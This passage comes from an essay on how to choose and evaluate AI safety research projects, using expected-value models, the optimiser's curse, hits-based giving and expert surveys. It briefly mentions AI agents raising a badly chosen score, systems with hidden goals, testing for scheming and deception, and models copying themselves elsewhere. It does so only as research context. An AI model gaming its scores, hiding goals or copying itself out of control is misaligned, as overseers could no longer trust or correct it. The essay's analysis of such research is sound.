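Some evidence from other sciences suggests that exploring is worthwhile. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific labs allocate resources, estimates by simulation that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. This is only a simulation, and it can't show how much the extra papers were worth.

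### When the result has to be ready

A test that a company needs before releasing a model is much less useful a month after the release. Perez gave this as one reason for working on adversarial robustness. Developers had to solve some safety problems before they built more capable models, so researchers had to work on those problems in the order they would come up.

Some research is useful only if there is enough time before human-level AI arrives. The Future of Life Institute interview suggests that if human-level AI were five years away, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent. With thirty years, they could do more theory.

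A long project can be the better choice even if it will probably come too late. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that dangerous AI systems will arrive within ten years. A ten-year theoretical project would prevent five incidents on average if she had time to finish it, so its expected impact is 0.4 × 5 = 2 incidents prevented. She could instead do one-year projects that prevent 0.1 incidents each on average. Even if she had time for ten, together they would be expected to prevent only one.

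*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, a forum post, takes this argument to its extreme. If nothing that people can finish soon would help, then short projects are worthless, and people should work on long ones even if they expect to have little time. The post's author says he doesn't hold this view of short-term work. A commenter replied that nobody could be confident of it, because people had done almost no work on short-term approaches.

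Early work on a distant problem can also turn out to be irrelevant. One risk raised in the same interview is that researchers might spend years making neural networks safe, only for developers to build human-level AI in a quite different way. So far, the leading systems are still neural networks.

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord called this "nearsightedness" and set it against several reasons to start early. A field is easier to steer before its researchers have settled on a direction. People who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and those who join early can recruit others. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding many researchers later can't make up for the lost years. Ord recommended putting more effort into setting the field's course, self-improvement and growing the field over the following decade.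 That decade has passed, so the case for direct research is now stronger.

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan with that uncertainty in mind. A researcher who is sure of one date will tend to overrate the projects that suit that date.

### Research that AI systems may soon do themselves

Sometimes waiting makes a project take much less work. Perez paid a company to write questions that test whether models want power, and each round took about a week. He then spent a weekend getting a language model to write the questions, which produced hundreds of tests. If AI systems will be able to do a project with almost no human effort two years from now, a researcher who does it by hand today brings the result forward by only two years.

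Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on how to solve alignment, is most optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where people often have no better check than to think about whether an argument is right. His plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to find safe ways of automating the rest. He warns that even then, people might not give the automated researchers enough time or computing power to do what is needed.

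Two experiments from the summer of 2026 fit this distinction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, out of small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five public benchmarks. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

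The best method for each behaviour also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

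Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct contest. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, but the researchers had only one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck made it look better than it was.

They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This is evidence that the agents didn't need help choosing a method, but people had already chosen the ten behaviours and the benchmarks. Those choices mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark.

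In another trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its usual alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72 per cent. The audit did not cover the other behaviours a company has to worry about. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains in their experiments would persist after extensive further training.

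Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also used Opus 4.8, but gave it much vaguer tasks. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

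The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, which is the mistake Steinhardt warns about. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

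Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the tasks, so the problem was not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5, and the results could soon look different.

### Does cheap execution make the choice more important?

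Suppose a researcher spends one month choosing a project and eleven carrying it out. If AI agents cut the eleven months to one, choosing takes half of her time instead of a twelfth. Perez's guide was written when people did most of this work by hand. For judging a collaborator, it gives a weight of 70 per cent to getting ideas to work quickly and only 20 per cent to the direction of the project. A reader has since asked whether the guide's advice still holds now that AI agents develop software.

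The answer depends on whether she can easily tell a good result from a bad one. If an experiment gives a score she can trust, she can try every method instead of choosing carefully among them, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment more or less did. But she has to be more careful about what the score measures, because agents that try 150 methods will also find ways to raise a badly chosen score.

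Without such a score, someone has to read the results and think about them. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because an expert needed days to review each one. If agents can produce a thousand papers a year but a researcher can properly judge only twenty, it matters a great deal which questions she gives the agents.

She might also approve work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't. This risk makes it more valuable to choose questions whose answers people can check, and to work on better ways of checking the rest.

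### When safety work does harm

At least one good example supports Critch's worry that alignment research speeds up the release of powerful systems. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made language models far more useful as commercial products. Better ways of judging research could have a similar effect. Carlsmith notes that the difficulty of evaluating research slows work on AI capabilities as well as alignment. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of AI research could drive rapid progress, because developers could train models against it.

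This harm belongs in H in the formula, and it needs its own counterfactual share. Suppose project C has a 30 per cent chance of helping a company build a dangerous system sooner, which would cause four serious incidents. If the company had a 50 per cent chance of finding the same technique without her, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6 incidents. C's score falls from 2.16 to 1.56, so project A, with 1.8, now has the highest score of the three.

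Safety research is a much smaller field than capabilities research. If both have logarithmic returns and a hundred times as much work has gone into capabilities, a result that saves each field one researcher-year advances safety by a hundred times as large a fraction. That is a decent reason not to worry about most safety papers. The argument is much weaker when a project gives capabilities researchers something they were missing, as human feedback did, because it may save them far more than one year.

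A researcher can sometimes reduce the harm without giving up the project, for example by sharing a method only with the people who need it for safety. This may also reduce the benefit, since fewer developers will know about the method and adopt it.

She should also be wary of deciding alone whether to publish. Suppose ten groups independently discover the same harmful technique, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 65 per cent. If she thinks a result is safe and several well-informed colleagues disagree, she may well be the one who is mistaken.

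## Estimating impact with explicit models

The researcher with the detector could estimate its effect by listing every step between her project and a prevented catastrophe, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. This is called a pathway model, and it is simply a theory of change with numbers in it. Hers might have five steps:

1. The detector works: 30 per cent.
2. Somebody builds an AI system with a hidden goal that would lead to an existential catastrophe: 5 per cent.
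3. The developer of that system uses the detector: 10 per cent.
4. The detector raises an alarm and the developer acts on it in time: 40 per cent.
5. No other safeguard would have prevented the catastrophe: 10 per cent.

The product is 0.006 per cent. People often state such results in basis points of existential risk, the probability that something destroys humanity's long-term future. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so her project would lower the risk by 0.6 basis points.

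She should estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A company that builds a system with a dangerous hidden goal is probably more careless than most, so at the third step she shouldn't use the share of all AI companies that would run her detector.

A common unit lets her compare the detector with something quite different, such as a treaty proposal. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, preventing one basis point of risk saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, on average. Counting future generations would make that number far larger, but it wouldn't change how projects that prevent extinction rank against each other, because it would multiply the value of each by the same amount. Counting them matters more to a funder comparing AI safety with malaria nets. Before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy listed that kind of comparison among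 the questions it wanted researchers to study. Coefficient Giving still says its methods for judging cost-effectiveness are most developed for global health.

### An estimate for a governance centre

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Nuño Sempere made a quick pathway model for GovAI, a centre that studies how governments and companies should handle AI. One of the 2018 grants had given $429,770 to this work, then at Oxford University. His model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He first gave each step a single number, then a range he was 90 per cent sure contained the right value.

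| Step | Single number | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | by 5 points, from 50% to 55% | by 0.1 to 10 points |

Sempere thought the last step was key. His main reason for the five points was that Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, was now head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this estimation method very crude.

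The single numbers multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points. Sempere's published answer is half that, 8.1 basis points. He seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50 per cent, although the rise from 50 to 55 per cent already accounts for it.

He published an average of 52 basis points for the ranges, but the ranges he states give about 5.2, so he probably misplaced a decimal point. A few lines later he uses 72 basis points to work out what the centre is worth.

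| Calculation | Published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 8.1 basis points | 16.2 |
| Average from the ranges | 52 | about 5.2 |

These slips reverse the effect of using ranges. In the published figures, GovAI looks six times as good when Sempere uses ranges instead of single numbers, but in the recomputed figures it looks only a third as good. It drops mainly because he changed his mind about the last step while writing down the ranges, and his new range averages about 2.6 points rather than 5.

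Sempere put a dollar value on risk reduction by borrowing an estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. GovAI would then be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion at 72 basis points, or $520 million to $5.2 billion at 5.2. *My cost-effectiveness unit* uses a lower price of $5 billion for a 1 per cent improvement in the future, or $50 million per basis point.

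GovAI's budget was far below any of these values, so Sempere concluded that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was right. That conclusion still holds after the tenfold error is corrected, which means that the model was hardly being used to decide anything. At $100 million per basis point, a grant of $430,000 is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least one part in 2.3 million. Almost any AI safety project with a plausible story would pass that test, and nobody can tell an effect slightly above that level from one slightly below it.

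The model also estimates the effect of everything GovAI does, but a funder needs to know the effect of one grant. If the 2018 grant produced a hundredth of the total effect, it was worth at least $5.2 million, or twelve times its cost. That would still be a good grant, but a couple of optimistic inputs could account for the whole advantage.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Using ranges doesn't automatically change the average. If the inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. But someone who writes down a single number usually gives a middle value rather than an average, and the two can be far apart.

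In Sempere's model, the median result is about 1.1 basis points. The mean is 5.2 basis points, nearly five times as high, because several inputs could be high at once. The 90 per cent range runs from about 0.06 to 20 basis points, so the top is more than 300 times the bottom. A reader who saw only the mean would not know how skewed or uncertain the estimate is.

Sempere adopted ranges because of an argument in the paper *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. People had multiplied single guesses about stars, planets and the origin of life, and concluded that our galaxy should contain many civilisations, so it was puzzling that nobody had found any. If wide ranges replace the single guesses, the average number of civilisations can still be large even though there is a good chance that we are alone.

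Ranges also show which guess most needs more work. In the GovAI model, it is how much the centre improves the outcome, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the spread, measured by the variance of the logarithm. About a third comes from the date of AGI, and almost none from whether DeepMind would be the British company to build it.

The inputs may not be independent, and this can change the average. Suppose a project has two steps, and each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent. If the two chances are unrelated, the average chance that both steps succeed is 1 per cent. If they are always high or low together, it is 1.8 per cent.

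### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a researcher carefully models the impact of thirty projects, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. She then picks the project with the highest estimate. That project is probably good, but she should expect it to do less good than she estimated, because picking the highest estimate favours projects she has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the shortfall can be substantial even when no single estimate is biased.

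*Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty such options, the highest would average about 2.

The effect is weaker when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler simulated this too, but a mistake in the simulation made most of their figures for disappointment too low. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right ones. The gaps and the disappointment below are in standard deviations of the estimation error:

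| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the payoffs of AI safety projects are as heavy-tailed as some people believe, the best project may be so far ahead that estimation errors rarely keep it from ranking first. Errors that affect every estimate equally don't change the ranking. For example, a researcher comparing thirty projects who is wrong about when AGI will arrive may be wrong about all of them in the same direction.

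The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the person choosing may have picked the right project and merely expect too much of it. But her choice is only reliable when all the estimates are about equally rough. When some are much rougher than others, she will tend to pick the wrong project.

The blogger titotal simulated this with thirty imaginary charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half of the charities had good evidence, and the errors in their estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives. The other half were "speculative", and their errors had a standard deviation of 200. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time. A donor who chose the top-ranked charity among those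 with good evidence would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the top-ranked charity overall.

Her own shortlist has the same problem. She can estimate the effect of a test for language models much more accurately than that of a mathematical theory that might matter for every future system. If she makes rough estimates of many such theories, one of them will probably look better than every test, even if the tests are just as valuable. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raises the same worry about comparing AI safety research with giving cash to poor people, since the short-term benefits of cash are much better known.

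### Correcting an estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed about the project before making the estimate. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, then

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = T² / (T² + E²)

Here T is the standard deviation of the true values, E is the standard deviation of the errors, and w is the weight on the estimate. In titotal's simulation, w is 0.8 for the charities with good evidence and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With this correction, the donor picked from the charities with good evidence 90 per cent of the time. She chose the better of the two leading charities about 75 per cent of the time, up from about 30 per cent.

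Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued for the same kind of correction in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He asks whether to eat at a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars or an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the older one. A beer-rating website corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. With this formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

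Since AI safety projects may differ in value by factors of ten or more, it makes sense to apply the correction to the logarithms of their values. Suppose the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The weight is then one half. A project estimated at 100 times the value of the typical one is two orders of magnitude above it, so the corrected estimate is one order of magnitude above it, or 10 times its value.

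The next table shows the same project with errors of different sizes. The last two columns are multiples of the median project.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected middle value | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 40 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 17 |

The average falls much more slowly than the median, because a few projects are enormously valuable and weak evidence can't rule out that this is one of them. A randomly chosen project has an average value of 14 on the same measure. An estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand therefore gives almost no information about the project.

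Expected impact is an average, so the last column is the right one for comparing projects with different amounts of evidence. When two projects have equally rough estimates, either column works. If the errors were one order of magnitude, a project that looked typical would have a corrected average of 3.8, a tenth of the 38 in the table.

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows the right inputs. Karnofsky wondered whether the prior for a charity that treats children for worms should be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and he had none of those averages. The problem is worse in AI safety, because nobody has ever observed how much a project lowered existential risk. If the true values vary by half an order of magnitude instead of one, the corrected median for the project estimated at 100 times falls from 10 to 2.5.

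Funders can also correct for the same error twice. GiveWell multiplies its estimate of deworming's benefits by 0.13, mostly because the estimate rests on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction for the optimiser's curse, because the 0.13 already allows for one of the curse's causes, a lucky trial. An AI safety funder who has already used cautious inputs should likewise be careful about adding a full correction.

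### Invented precision and missing steps

Many people object that a number like 12 per cent for AGI before 2030 is made up, and that multiplying four such numbers produces a result that looks scientific but isn't. The GovAI model certainly isn't precise enough to justify two significant figures. Sempere answers this kind of worry by arguing that an explicit model is easier to scrutinise and challenge because its parts are visible. For example, a reader can find Sempere's own mistakes in a few minutes with a calculator, which would be impossible if he had only written that GovAI seemed like an excellent grant.

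Replacing the model with a gut feeling doesn't remove the optimiser's curse either. Someone who ranks projects by how exciting they seem will also tend to pick one she has overrated.

Using several weaker arguments may be better than relying on one long calculation. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* prefers this approach, known as cluster thinking, to a single chain of estimates with a correction at the end. If one input in a chain is a hundred times too high, the whole answer will be too. In cluster thinking, the model is one consideration among others, such as the team's record and expert opinion, and none of them can outweigh all the rest. But if a project really is a hundred times better than the others, cluster thinking will hide much of its advantage.

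GiveWell has far better data than any AI safety funder. Even so, GiveWell (2026) explains that it uses its models mainly to find out whether a programme is cost-effective enough to consider funding, not to rank programmes above that level.

A missing step can make an estimate too high or too low. The researcher's estimate will be too high if she forgets that a company has to give her detector access to the model's internal activity, and too low if she forgets that her code might help other researchers. The GovAI model doesn't count any good the centre might do by influencing American companies, by training people who go on to work elsewhere, or in cases where AGI is built after 2030. If training people is the centre's main contribution, the model probably misses most of the centre's value.

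She can also get a lower answer by dividing the story into more steps. Three steps with an 80 per cent chance each give 51 per cent, and ten give 11 per cent. The 11 per cent is right if each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded. But people tend to give every step a middling probability without asking how much the earlier successes should raise it. A company that has paid for the detector, installed it and trained its staff to use it is much more likely than a random company to act on an alarm.

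Sempere notes that GovAI had a very clearly written account of how it expected to have an impact. He adds that other groups may not have one, and that writing one might take too long for a small grant. He thinks templates could help. They would also make comparisons between projects fairer, since a funder would at least leave out the same kinds of steps for each one.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

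Critics of AI safety sometimes say that the case for reducing existential risk has the same flaw as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to help trillions of people. The stranger's claim is almost certainly false, but however unlikely it is, the expected value of paying will exceed five dollars if the number of people is large enough. Karnofsky met many people who argued that charities working against extinction must be the best ones, because the stakes were so high that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

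His answer is the same correction as before. Measure the value of actions in standard deviations, so that a typical good deed is worth about 1, and let the prior average be zero. If someone claims that an action is worth X, and the error in the claim is as large as X itself, the corrected value is

X / (X² + 1)

This gives 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. A larger claim without better evidence therefore deserves less attention.

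This result depends on the assumption that values follow a bell curve, which makes extremely valuable actions practically impossible. If values are spread over orders of magnitude, as in the table above, the estimate for a project backed only by an ungrounded claim is the average value of its kind rather than almost nothing. The mugger's promise is still no good reason to prefer that project to others of its kind. But someone who believes that payoffs are heavy-tailed can't use Karnofsky's formula to dismiss every speculative project.

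Most AI safety work isn't much like Pascal's mugging, where the probability is tiny because there is no evidence for the mugger's claim. A researcher's chance of making the difference can be tiny because they do a small part of a large job. If a thousand researchers together lower the risk by five percentage points, each lowers it by 0.005 points on average, and it would be silly for all thousand to stop work because that number is small. The argument needs good evidence for the five points, and people disagree about whether we have it.

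Open Philanthropy's list of research questions distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. It is clear how to bet on a fair coin, but less clear how to treat a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years when the person who gave that estimate can do little to improve it. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with using probabilities in principle, but doubted that arriving at them by introspection would work in the harder cases, and had no fully satisfactory alternative.

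### When nobody knows whether the effect is good

Sempere's range for GovAI's effect is entirely above zero, so his model excludes the possibility that the centre makes things worse. If there were a 20 per cent chance that the effect was equally large but harmful, the average would fall from 5.2 to 3.1 basis points.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves has examined the more troubling case in which people are clueless about whether an action does more good than harm. She distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. An example of the first is choosing which train to catch. Catching a later train changes whom a person meets, and perhaps which children are born a century later. One of those children might become a tyrant, but the earlier train could have led to a tyrant just as easily. Since the person has no reason to think either outcome more likely, they can treat these effects as cancelling out.

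In the other kind, there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. The disagreement between Critch and Christiano about alignment research is an example. Suppose a project lowers existential risk by 5 basis points if Christiano is right, and raises it by 4 if Critch is right, because it speeds up the release of dangerous systems. If the researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Christiano is right, the project lowers the risk by 0.5 basis points on average. At 40 per cent, it raises the risk by 0.4. If she can't say which probability is more accurate, she can't use the model to decide whether to do the project.

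She could accept only projects that look good under every probability she finds reasonable, but few ambitious projects would pass, and turning a project down also has consequences she can't foresee. If she could instead resolve the disagreement before starting, she would do the project only when it helped, which would lower the risk by 2.5 basis points on average instead of 0.5. Studying how companies decide when to release a system might therefore be worth more than the project.

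### Hits-based giving

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that the funder was open to supporting work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. This seems hard to reconcile with his earlier scepticism. The funder would value a million-dollar grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky called this approach "hits-based giving", and suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does.

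One of his historical examples is the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Another is Katharine McCormick, who funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill. A fund that had backed one of these and many failures would still have done very well.

Karnofsky also argued that a funder looking for such hits should not require strong evidence or defer to experts, since a project with strong evidence and expert support will usually have other funders already. To judge a project's importance, he would ask how much good it would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, which is close to Shlegeris's best-case question. He would also ask how much damage it could do if it were misguided.

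The two positions don't quite contradict each other. In 2011 he objected to trusting rough estimates, but a project can be likely to fail even when its chances are well known, like a bet on a single number in roulette. The grants he had in mind in 2016 were different, because he was willing to make them without strong evidence. He proposed to rely instead on staff who knew a field deeply, or on trusted people who did. This makes sense if their knowledge reduces the errors in the estimates. If it mostly gives them more ideas to be enthusiastic about, they will suffer from the optimiser's curse more than other people.

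The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It keeps the example of the two grants but adds that the staff suspect their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. This can be a practical reason to choose a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated impact. The funder also names some disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, which would spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved any lives. Its grantees campaigned for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but the government never authorised most of the proposed money.

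The historical successes are weaker evidence than they look, because few people remember the bold grants that failed. Karnofsky acknowledged this possibility, though he thought his examples did not come from a huge number of attempts. A funder also can't easily tell from its own record whether its estimates are right. Suppose it makes twenty grants and gives each a 10 per cent chance of success, when the true chance is 5 per cent. It would still see two or more successes about a quarter of the time. If the true chance were 10 per cent, it would see fewer than two about 40 per cent of the time. Twenty grants are therefore too few to tell whether the portfolio is worth half as much as the funder thinks.

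Coefficient Giving asks its staff to forecast the odds of success before a grant and tracks how those forecasts turn out. Over hundreds of grants, this could show how overconfident staff are about things they can observe, such as whether a team finishes its detector or a company adopts it, but not whether they are right about the later steps in the model, such as whether the detector prevents a catastrophe.

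## Ranking projects by expert judgement

A funder can ask people who know the field how good each project looks. This takes less time than modelling every project, and an expert may notice things a model leaves out, such as that the method has already failed in three other labs.

Experts' ratings are useful only if experts roughly agree and the projects they rate highly turn out better than the rest. People have made a few small attempts to see how far experts in AI safety agree. The evidence on whether highly rated projects turn out better comes from other fields, where people can measure at least some of the results.

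### A survey of 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked technical safety research for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025, rating an average of about five areas each.

For each area, the researchers said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

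- **Importance**: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability**: an extra $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get each area's "promise", which can be at most 25. These five areas came top:

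| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
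| Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, one person can change the order. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have come third. If one of its tractability ratings had also been a point lower, it would have come fifth. The sixth-place ranking, for detecting abilities that earlier tests missed, is more reliable because sixteen people rated that area and they agreed unusually closely.

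Averages can also hide deep disagreement. Twelve raters gave an average score of 3.92 to the importance of building AI systems whose safety people can verify. But the standard deviation was about 1.6, so most of them must have thought this work very important while a few disagreed.

Another 29 areas have no rank because fewer than three people rated them on one or both questions. These include every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, so the survey doesn't show whether experts agree with Critch, who scored accountability as one of the two most helpful areas.

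O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited lead authors from each area, and asked respondents to rate only the areas they knew. These people know the most about the work, but they also have reason to think well of it. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. Since the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how far people favoured their own work. Different people also rated different areas, so an area could rank highly just because its raters were generous.

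### Important areas that need more than $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues also list the areas where importance exceeded tractability by the most. Their summary counts eight such areas, but the full list has nine:

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Protecting the AI supply chain from tampering | 4.57 | 3.00 |
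| Understanding how language models reason internally | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in isolated, confidential computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |
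| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Most of these are security problems, for which O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. But experts did not rate the areas as hopeless at $10 million. Only two of the nine have a tractability score below 3, the neutral answer, and understanding how models reason even ranks twelfth for promise.

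### Why promise is not expected impact

The people surveyed rated how strongly they agreed with a statement. They did not estimate payoff or chance of success, so the promise score is not the product of the two, even though it looks like it. Someone who thinks one area would reduce risk a hundred times as much as another can still be equally sure that both would reduce it significantly, and both areas will get a 5.

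The scores therefore can't show very large differences in value between areas, such as a factor of a thousand. The top area scores 21.25 and the bottom one 4.67, so the best looks less than five times as promising as the worst. The definition of severe harm makes this worse, because work that would prevent human extinction and work that would prevent one accident with 200 deaths can both get full marks for importance.

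The ranking also depends partly on the scale used for the answers. Understanding how models reason scores 5 × 3.5 = 17.5, slightly ahead of improving evaluation methods, which scores 4.14 × 4.2 = 17.4. If the same answers ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would be 10.0 and 10.06, and improving evaluation methods would rank higher.

The two statements also describe different achievements, since importance is about solving an area's core challenges and tractability is about making significant progress. Suppose that solving one area would prevent 1,000 serious incidents, and that $10 million would prevent a fiftieth of them, or 20. Solving another would prevent 100, and the same money would prevent half of them, or 50. Experts could reasonably give both areas a 5 for importance and a 5 for tractability, but the money would prevent two and a half times as many incidents in the second.

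Finally, the score leaves out what other people would do anyway and any harm the research might cause. AI companies already run many tests for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this work still gets too little money, but the ratings don't reflect that. One survey respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help people build more capable AI, which might cancel out the safety benefits.

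### The two-year limit and theory

Theoretical research ranked low in the survey. Of the 76 ranked areas, decision theory came 53rd and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. The lowest-ranked areas were about the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

The tractability question puts such work at a disadvantage. A ten-year theoretical project could be well worth funding, but after two years the researchers might have only a few definitions and some failed proofs. An expert who believed in the project could still disagree that $10 million would bring significant, measurable progress by then. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions favour work with near-term results.

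But the time limit doesn't fully explain the low ranks, because the experts also thought theory less important. Decision theory scored 3.70 for importance and 3.20 for tractability. Even if its tractability were 4.25, the same as the top-ranked area's, its promise would be about 15.7 and it would rank only 22nd. Embedded agency would rank 28th by the same calculation. So a funder who rejects these low ranks has to disagree with the experts about importance as well as time.

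### Comparing research in pairs

Pairwise comparison avoids the narrow five-point scale by asking people how many times as valuable one thing is as another. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tried this with six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. They compared 15 pieces of writing, ranging from an internet forum comment to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory.

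An app showed each researcher two works at a time, and the researcher typed in a ratio comparing them, such as 10 or 0.01. The app used a sorting method that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons and prevents circular rankings.

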